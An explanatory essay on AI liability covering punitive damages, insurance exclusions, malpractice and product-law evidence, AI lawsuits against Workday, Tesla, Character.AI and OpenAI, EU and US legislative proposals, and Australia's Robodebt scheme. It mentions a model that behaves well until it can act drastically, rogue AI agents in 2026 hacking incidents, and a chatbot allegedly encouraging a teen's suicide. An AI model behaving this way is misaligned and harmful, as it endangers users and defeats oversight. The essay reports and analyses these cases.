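Nobody knows how many warnings to expect. Weil sees no strong reason to think they will be rare, but accepts that liability would fail if they were. The most worrying case is a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do something drastic, a possibility Weil mentions when describing the clinical trial. Such a model might cause no smaller accidents to sue over. Weil also acknowledges that precautions that prevent small accidents may do little to prevent large ones.

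American law is also a serious obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. State courts and legislatures could change that requirement, as Weil suggests, but they can't remove limits that the US Supreme Court has found in the Constitution. In 2003 the Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and Weil's example has a ratio of 200 to one. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which excludes nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

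Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. In Weil's example, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million if the jury chose 0.02 per cent, and rise to $20 billion if it chose 2 per cent. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, before they have seen the system fail. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a regulator who guesses wrong can revise the rule next year, whereas a company can't take back the money it has paid.

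Another objection is that strict liability would slow innovation. Weil replies that it would stop only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that the government can subsidise projects with wide public benefits. Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. Many victims already have health insurance, and the company's liability insurance covers the same injuries again, so customers pay for the duplication through higher prices. This objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, which no health insurer could cover either.

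Finally, Weil wants developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous abilities of their models. A developer could release a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough capital to cover itself. This helps if a company's managers are too optimistic, because someone more cautious must agree to take the risk. But the plan depends on insurers being willing and able to judge the risks of AI.

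### How insurers treat AI

For years most business insurance policies covered AI accidents by default because they didn't mention AI, which the industry calls "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard policies that many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove this cover. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The clause defines generative AI as a model trained on data that can create "content or responses", so insurers and customers may well argue over whether a drug dose or a credit score counts as a response.

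Under an AI exclusion, if a builder uses AI for one estimate and that estimate contributes to an accident, the insurer may refuse the whole claim. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that insurers had 2,369 state-level filings of such exclusions in force by the end of July, up from none in mid-2025. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and it doesn't show how many customers have the clause in their policies. Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway are among the insurers that have filed. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, citing The Information, reports that state regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests from major insurers.

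Insurers have good reason to worry, because many of their customers rely on the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million AI accident in any year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are independent, it will nearly always pay between $4 million and $16 million, a range it can plan for. If all 1,000 businesses use one model and it fails for all of them together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but a single $1 billion payout could ruin the insurer.

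*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this reliance on shared models the one genuinely new problem for insurers. It compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers cover some AI risks and exclude others. Munich Re, for example, has insured companies since 2018 against models whose performance declines as the world changes, and other insurers advertise cover for false statements by chatbots. The comparison relies on what insurers say in public, so it probably overstates what they would pay for. The largest developers still can't buy enough cover, and Trout reports that insurers are "balking" at the multibillion-dollar lawsuits that OpenAI and Anthropic face.

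An insurance exclusion may make a rich company more careful, because the company must then pay for its own accidents. The pump company has only $4 million, so it has less to lose than the $10 million its insurer would have paid, and the injured patients go without the other $6 million.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can make AI companies safer, because they have struggled for two decades to make their customers safer from hackers. Companies hid most attacks, so insurers had little data, and hackers kept changing their methods. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. They assessed security through questionnaires that missed important details, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so a customer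 that improved its security often paid no less. Some insurers also supplied lawyers who reduced the customer's liability, but not anyone's risk, by discouraging investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a future plaintiff obtained the report.

Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on proven protections such as multi-factor authentication. Insurers can also test an AI system directly before covering it. Even a crude premium based on a company's size discourages excessive activity, because the company pays more as it does more, but such a premium doesn't reward care.

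For catastrophes, Trout uses nuclear power as the example. Insurers in the 1970s had very little data, but their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Trout would like AI developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear operators did. Dattani (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. Members would have a reason to inspect one another because they would share the cost of a disaster. But reactors in the 1970s changed slowly and a few designs dominated, so the insurers' success is only limited evidence that anyone could price the risk of an AI model that its developer replaces within months.

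Trout's other main example is workers' compensation, the laws that made American employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Most states adopted them in the 1910s, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But that fall began years after the laws, there is no comparison group, and machinery and working conditions were also changing. Better studies disagree with each other. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that American workplace deaths would be more than 20 per cent higher without workers' compensation. Price Fishback, studying early twentieth-century coal mines, found that deaths rose after states adopted workers' compensation. One plausible explanation is that mine owners found it cheaper to pay for accidents than to supervise miners who worked alone underground.

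Compulsory insurance can also make people careless. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states as the states changed their insurance and liability rules for drivers between 1970 and 1998. They found that wider insurance led to more road deaths, and that laws limiting drivers' liability raised deaths by about 6 per cent. Drivers have stronger reasons than software companies to avoid crashes, since they may die in them, so the effect on a company could be larger.

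### Evidence from hospitals

Medicine offers the most evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit improves safety, because American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. But few victims of malpractice receive compensation. Researchers at Harvard reviewed more than 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care, of whom only eight had filed a claim. In 2006 David Studdert and colleagues examined 1,452 closed malpractice claims and found that for every dollar of compensation, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administrative costs.

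Doctors often say that fear of lawsuits makes them order unnecessary tests, a habit known as defensive medicine. In a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in high-risk specialties, 93 per cent reported doing this or something similar, and 42 per cent had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by giving up risky procedures. Doctors who want the law changed have a reason to exaggerate, so studies of what doctors do are more useful than surveys.

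In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared elderly heart patients in states that had limited malpractice damages with those in other states. Hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent after the limits, and patients were no more likely to die or suffer serious complications. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found something similar in the American military in 2019. Active-duty patients couldn't sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber used base closures, which moved patients between military and civilian hospitals, to estimate that immunity from lawsuits cut hospital spending by about 5 per cent with no measurable harm to patients.

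These studies suggest that some of the care that liability produces is wasted. But deaths are a crude measure of safety. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black used a finer one, preventable mishaps such as surgeons leaving objects inside patients. In five states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, these mishaps gradually became more common than in states without new caps. Both results could be true if lawsuits push doctors to order scans of little value and hospitals to keep up dull routines like counting sponges.

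The details of a liability rule can matter more than its severity. Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001. When states capped damages, doctors performed more caesareans and mothers had more complications, so fear of lawsuits had apparently prevented some unnecessary surgery. Some states also had a rule that could make one defendant pay for the others' share of the fault, which meant a careless doctor could leave a rich hospital to pay most of the damages. When states ended that rule, caesareans and complications both fell.

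Lawsuits can also reveal how accidents happen. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on old claims. Breathing problems accounted for about a third of the 1,541 claims in an early review, and the reviewers judged many of them preventable with better monitoring. Anaesthetists widely adopted oxygen monitors in the same period, though nobody can say how much of the later improvement in safety came from studying the files. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers lack this kind of record for AI.

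### Vaccines, aircraft and implants

The clearest cases of liability driving something useful off the market involve products. Between 1978 and 1981 Americans filed nine lawsuits against makers of the combined vaccine for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year, many over brain damage that later research did not link to the vaccine. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated its possible liability at 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress replaced most of these lawsuits with a fund that compensates victims without proof of fault, funded by a tax on each dose. A vaccine protects many people who never buy it, so its maker can earn far less than the vaccine is worth and still be liable for all the harm from its side effects. The same may be true of some uses of AI in medicine.

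Liability can also make customers less careful. Since 1994 American manufacturers have generally not been liable for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft before and after they passed that age and found that accidents became less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners and pilots seem to have been more careful when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. A manufacturer can do little to redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so the study is much weaker evidence on whether liability leads to safer new planes. AI developers can update a product after selling it, so they have more opportunity to respond to liability.

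In 2007, Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd compared states over two decades and estimated that laws limiting liability had prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths, perhaps because medicines and safety equipment became cheaper. Their figures exclude road accidents, and one of the reforms they studied was associated with more deaths. States that limit liability may also differ from others in ways that affect accidents, so this estimate is much less certain than the findings on particular products.

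Moderate liability may even encourage innovation. In 1993 Viscusi and Moore compared American manufacturing industries and found that companies spent more on developing products as their liability costs rose, but that this spending fell when those costs became very high.

The closest parallel to AI is probably the market for medical implants. A small company called Vitek made jaw implants whose coating contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from DuPont, the chemical company. The implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defence. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for new implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices, while the suppliers, which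 had plenty of other customers, kept inventing much as before. Congress responded in 1998 by protecting suppliers from most implant lawsuits if their materials met the agreed specifications, which left patients dependent again on whatever the implant maker could pay. Like DuPont, an AI developer that sells its model to thousands of businesses for a few cents per use could refuse to serve hospitals, especially if the companies that build medical products on the model cannot pay for their own mistakes.

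## Can people harmed by AI win in court, and have lawsuits changed AI products?

The threat of damages makes a company careful only if injured people can win, or at least get far enough in court to worry the company, and some now do. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death involving its driver-assistance software, and in January 2026 Google and a chatbot company agreed to settle with a mother whose son had died. Many other claimants struggle to prove their claims because the company they are suing holds the records of what its software did.

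A claimant normally has to prove four things. The table shows how they apply to a patient whose drug pump gave a dangerous dose and to the van buyer, who lost two months of work because of a merged file.

| What she must prove | The pump patient | The van buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty: the company had to take care not to harm her | Usually easy, because makers owe this duty to people their products may injure | Hard against the vendor, because courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss |
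| Fault or defect | She needs the company's test records | She needs to know how the broker matched names |
| Causation | The software hurt her, not her illness or a nurse's mistake | The bank would have lent to her if her file had been right |
| Damage | An injury and medical bills | Two months of earnings |

The patient often doesn't have to prove carelessness, since American and European law both make manufacturers liable for defective products, but she still has to prove the defect. In ordinary software, an expert can look for the faulty line of code. A machine-learning model may have no such line, so the expert has to show that it gives dangerous doses too often or that a safer design was available. That could take thousands of test runs on the version that injured her, which the company may have since replaced. In the United States, she may also have to argue that software is a "product".

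### Europe's new rules of proof

The EU revised its Product Liability Directive with these problems in mind. The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Software counts as a product, whether it is built into a device or delivered over the internet, and the developer of an AI model inside someone else's product can also be liable. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

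Suppose the patient sues the pump company under the new rules. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Delivering ten times the prescribed dose would be an obvious malfunction, though delivering 15 per cent too much might not be. Once she establishes a defect, the court presumes it caused her injury if defects of that kind typically cause such injuries.

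Even with the documents, she may be unable to explain what the model did. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. This helps more in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, than in Ireland, where judges already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

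It also lets a company in most countries escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model did something no researcher had seen before will probably try this defence. But the developer can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from an update or from learning that the developer controlled.

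The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Covington (2025), a law firm that expects claims to increase, notes that the Directive now covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. The Directive's preamble rules out claims based only on financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. The van buyer and a job applicant rejected by biased software would therefore get nothing under it, and would have to use credit, data protection or discrimination law.

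Each country must also write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many left this late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that about a third of member states had published draft laws. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, predicts that procedures will differ between countries and that court guidance will take some time. Claimants can't normally enforce a directive directly against a company, so a patient injured in a country that missed the deadline would have to sue under the old law. She might also have a claim against the state for the delay.

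A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of September 2022, would have filled part of the gap. It would have covered claims based on fault, including discrimination claims where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presumed a link between a company's carelessness and what its system did. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement between the Parliament and national governments. The announcement came a day after the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules in Paris, and the Commission completed the withdrawal that October. Axel Voss, the member of parliament in charge of the proposal, blamed industry lobbying. But several governments had already doubted that Europe needed a second liability law, so the proposal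 might have failed without outside pressure.

### One hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and, by his account, got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Workday replied that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape it by handing their hiring to someone else. The order dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let Mobley argue *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages one group whatever its purpose.

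The ruling was important for anyone who wants to sue a developer, but it decided only that Mobley's account, if true, would be enough to support a claim. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim in May 2025, and later included people scored by a second Workday product, HiredScore. More than 15,000 joined. Provisional permission is fairly easy to get, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), an American law firm, warned that the court would apply much stricter scrutiny once both sides had exchanged evidence.

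In September 2026, Mobley's lawyers asked to represent much larger groups of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's response of 10 November. Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 applicants, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also argues that customers switch the features on themselves, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that the data contain no ages. It adds that the applicants' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Judge Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

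Causation is hard here because most applications fail anyway. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the applicants' figures for 2024: 356 million applications through Workday and 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Suppose employers would interview 10 of every 100 older applicants without the software and 6 with it. The software costs four people an interview. But 94 people now get a rejection, and 90 of them would have had one regardless:

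chance that the software caused one person's rejection = 4 ÷ 94 = about 4 per cent

A civil court normally requires proof that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so none of the 94 could win alone on these numbers. Together they could easily show the harm if somebody has the data, which is why the dispute over whether they may sue as a group matters so much.

The same arithmetic weakens Workday's point that applicants report the same outcome, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. People join a lawsuit about rejection because employers rejected them, so they would report the same outcome from both groups of employers even if the software were badly biased. The missing ages are a more serious problem for the applicants, though an expert might estimate them from graduation dates, with some error.

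Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications. There is no reported change to the software that anyone has tied to the case.

### A verdict against Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

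The obvious obstacle in *Benavides v. Tesla* was McGee, who admitted that he was not watching the road. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. Tesla argued that no car of that year could have prevented the crash. The claimants answered that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and that its marketing led them to trust the system too much. The jury accepted that the car was defective and the warnings inadequate, and it divided the blame, with two-thirds for McGee and one-third for Tesla:

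Tesla's share of the compensation = 33% × $129 million = $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. That is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, well below the Supreme Court's rough limit of nine times. Tesla had said it would appeal the verdict, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it.

The claimants might have lost without crash data that Tesla had told them it didn't have. *The Washington Post* reported that an expert hired by the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer and found that the car had sent it to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla described its failure to produce the data as a mistake. The claimants were lucky that a copy survived in the wreck, since a job applicant challenging a hiring algorithm would have no such device to examine.

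### Chatbots and young people

The families in the next two cases could read much of the evidence because it was in their sons' chat histories. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October for negligence and defective design. She also sued its founders and Google, which had hired them back and licensed their technology.

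Character Technologies argued that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the American constitution. In May 2025 the judge declined to accept this so early in the case. She let the product claims continue where they concerned the app's design, such as missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia would still have had to prove causation, which is difficult because American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act that breaks the chain of responsibility. A jury will not decide that question, because Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on confidential terms.

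*Raine v. OpenAI* is a similar case about a general-purpose product. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025. His parents sued in August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, saying that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk for years before he used it, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

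Those points are relevant to causation and shared blame, and a jury could take them seriously. But on the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. If the parents can show that the company knew this earlier, they will have a much stronger argument that it was at fault.

### Google's own words

Claimants have an easier time when the harm is visible on the screen. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. The main obstacle was that search engines are usually protected from liability for other people's content. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court also rejected the defence that users can check the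 answer for themselves.

The claimant didn't have to explain how the model works, because anyone can compare a sentence with the facts, as with a newspaper. Schneier thinks the German ruling could be devastating for the feature if the ruling survives. Multiplying all of Google's searches by an error rate of 10 per cent, Schneier calculates that Google produces 16,000 mistaken summaries every second. This figure is too high if many searches produce no summary, and most errors harm nobody. A Canadian musician, Ashley MacIsaac, is suing in Ontario over a summary that wrongly described him as a sex offender. Schneier doesn't mention any change Google has made because of the German ruling.

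### What changed, and when

Companies did change several of these products. The table lists the main dated changes with the events that came shortly before them.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers | A two-year federal safety investigation |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announced suicide-prevention messages and stricter filters for minors | Garcia's lawsuit, the same week |
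| September 2025 | OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT | The Raines' lawsuit, a federal inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| November 2025 | Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s | Several lawsuits, the same inquiry, a new California law and a Senate bill |
| Early 2026 | Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing | A state ruling that the name misled buyers |

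Tesla's changes have the clearest cause. California's vehicle regulator had threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars, and withdrew the threat once Tesla dropped the name. The recall followed a federal investigation. The Florida verdict came too late to explain the recall and did not require the new name, though the prospect of more verdicts may have made Tesla more willing to accept both changes. The recall may not have fixed the problem, because the federal regulator opened a new investigation four months later, after crashes in cars that had the update.

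Character.AI's first changes came too soon for the lawsuit to explain them fully, since a company can't design new filters in a day. Character.AI said it had been working on safety for six months, though it may have known for some time that Garcia would sue. When it closed open-ended chat to minors a year later, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but it was facing several and had an obvious reason not to. The day before the announcement, a senator had also introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors.

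The best evidence that a lawsuit influenced an AI product comes from OpenAI. On the day the Raines sued, it published an account of its safety work and plans for parental controls. It said it had intended to publish the account later but moved it up because of recent tragedies. A week later it promised to release the controls within a month, and it did. This suggests that the lawsuit affected at least the timing, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have released the same controls in 2026 without it.

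In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. A senator opened an investigation, and within weeks Meta restricted what the chatbots would discuss with teenagers. No bereaved family had brought a case like the Raines' against it. The press and legislators can therefore produce similar changes by themselves, though Meta faced other lawsuits about child safety and could see what was happening to its competitors.

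These causes also overlap somewhat. Garcia and Adam Raine's father both testified to the Senate in September 2025, and reporters learned many of the details from their complaints. Lawsuits give journalists and legislators documents they couldn't otherwise get.

Even a change that a lawsuit clearly caused may not make anyone safer. ChatGPT's parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. To find out whether they help, researchers would need to test versions of ChatGPT from before and after the change on the same long conversations with a distressed user, or get figures from OpenAI on how often its safeguards fail in real conversations.

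American law removes one reason for companies to delay safety fixes. In federal court, a claimant generally can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the original product was defective.

### Moving the cost to someone else

A company that fears lawsuits can also leave its product unchanged and arrange for someone else to bear the loss. The cheapest way is a disclaimer, such as a line under each answer warning that AI makes mistakes. It may prevent some harm if people read it, but it didn't persuade the German court. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal also rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. Europe's new Directive bars companies from using a contract to limit their liability to an injured person.

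Terms of use can also send a dispute to *arbitration*, where a private arbitrator decides it, usually out of public view and without a jury. The mother of a Texas teenager told the Senate in 2025 that Character Technologies had tried to force her into arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100. The company denied relying on any such cap. Courts don't always enforce these clauses. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to send customers of Elon Musk's xAI to arbitration over subscription charges because the terms weren't conspicuous enough on the sign-up page. A company could presumably fix that by placing the notice more prominently, which would leave customers no better off.

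Developers can pass liability to the businesses that use their software. Suppose a vendor charges an employer $50,000 a year and its contract caps its total liability at one year's fee. If the software's bias costs the employer $2 million in damages, the employer bears $1.95 million. This could improve safety if the employer can prevent the harm, for instance by switching the feature off, but the employer can't retrain the model and may know less about the bias than the vendor does. Colorado's new act voids contracts that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination in this way. In most places job applicants can still sue the employer, so the cap mainly affects which company has a reason to fix the software.

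Confidential settlements compensate claimants, who may badly need the money and not want to relive a death in court. But everyone else loses out, because a settlement sets no precedent and can keep internal documents secret. Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in a crash with Autopilot on, just before a trial in April 2024. In *Benavides*, it reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, and the jury heard the evidence about the missing crash data. A company facing many similar claims can save money by paying one family far more than its claim is worth in return for silence.

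### The proposals in Congress

The hacking incidents of 2026 gave American legislators a new reason to consider liability. At the end of September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also clarify that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) wrote that the senators had introduced the bill, but a day later, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, LaCasse described it as still planned.

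Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because a claimant normally has to show that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could point out that it had confined its models to a sandbox, which is some evidence that it took the danger seriously. Someone who can already sue for negligence under state law might therefore gain little from Hawley's bill. But jurors may be less forgiving than the legal test implies. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that juries may see an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as a sign of poor safeguards.

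Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's subcommittee that existing hacking laws fit AI badly because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a test that legislators wrote for people. He proposed letting victims of an AI agent's cyberattack sue its developer and deployer under the main federal hacking law, which now expressly excludes claims over negligently designed software. LaCasse reports that Ohm also wants strict liability where such an attack causes death or serious injury. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a CLAIM Act that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

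A separate group of senators has been negotiating a "duty of care", which is closer to regulation than to liability. Rozen (2026) reports in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, and that the government could seek to block a release, with a role for the federal courts.

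Opponents mostly argue that such laws would help China. Two Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep competing. American companies would have to pay for precautions and lawsuits that a Chinese rival might avoid. A Chinese company selling in the United States would face the same law, but an American court would struggle to collect damages if the company had no American assets. If people download a model's weights and run it themselves, there may be nobody to sue. The argument is therefore stronger for open models than for services that a foreign company sells to American customers. It is an even weaker reason to excuse a company whose model has broken into someone else's computers.

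President Trump objects that the government already has the powers it needs to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Citing Reuters, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 took this to mean that he would not sign a new law (*美参议院酝酿AI监管立法*, 2026). California's lawsuit against OpenAI lends the objection some support because it relies on older consumer-protection law. Ohm also praised the flexibility of the common law, but still asked Congress to change the statutes. At the end of September, the White House favored safety commitments that AI executives signed and that Trump called "morally binding". If an AI agent emptied someone's bank account, that person couldn't sue over a breach of those commitments.

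The duty of care is also vague. Reuters could not establish what would count as a reasonable precaution, and a developer that can't tell what the law requires may spend its money on lawyers and paperwork. Courts took many years to define "reasonable care" in other industries, and they needed a steady supply of cases to do it. People who want stronger liability also have reason to be wary of the draft, which would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If the final text also displaced ordinary state claims for negligence and defective products, claimants would lose the kind of law that Garcia and the Raines relied on and would have to depend on the federal government to enforce the new duty.

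## What can the three tools do when the system belongs to the state?

Governments use automated systems to decide who gets a benefit, whom to investigate for fraud and who owes them money. People can't switch welfare agencies the way they can switch banks, so an agency doesn't lose customers when its system makes many errors. The agency can often cut a benefit or keep a tax refund without going to court first. If it loses a lawsuit, taxpayers pay the damages, so the officials who designed the system have less reason to worry about damages than a company's owners would. Many governments and officials also have some *immunity*, a legal protection from claims for damages.

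But public bodies have legal duties that banks don't. They may do only what the law authorises, and a court can stop a system that goes further even if nobody proves carelessness. Constitutions and administrative law often require an agency to give people notice, reasons and a chance to reply. The US Supreme Court held in 1970, for instance, that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's welfare payments. Australian law lets people ask for the reasons behind many federal decisions. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but courts often find one where fairness requires it. Stopping a government's system can therefore be easier than making the government pay for the harm, though it can still take years, as it did in Australia.

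### How Robodebt created false debts

Australians on welfare report their earnings every fortnight because each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office had annual figures. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software used *income averaging*, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than she had reported, she had to show that she hadn't under-reported, and if she couldn't, the department demanded repayment.

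Suppose a woman earns $26,000 (in Australian dollars, as in the rest of the Robodebt story) during 13 fortnights at a café and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing, correctly reports nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight:

averaged income = $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

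supposed overpayment = 50% × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

She owes nothing. Her annual income is correct and so is the division, but she didn't earn the money evenly. If she had earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden it, the same calculation would have given the right debt. The method was therefore worst for people with casual or seasonal work, which is common among people who move on and off benefits. The department also added a 10 per cent penalty to many debts, which would add $585 here.

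Officials sometimes used averaging before 2015, but generally after trying to get the real figures from employers. Robodebt left recipients to get those figures themselves.

### Who knew that it was unlawful?

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an account of the later public inquiry in the legal magazine LSJ. In February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. One of them, Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, approved further work on it. Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet left out averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. Ministers approved it in March as part of a package they expected to save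 $1.7 billion over five years.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, concluded in 2023 that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal position had changed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people and found that Morrison had not engaged in corrupt conduct. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) argues that the NACC's report also clears him of misleading Cabinet.

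The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading the other department while officials were preparing the proposal, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in early 2017 after heavy press criticism, and Wilson left the 2014 legal advice out of the first response to the inquiry. That April the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The commission did not refer either official for prosecution, partly because a criminal court could not hear their key admissions.

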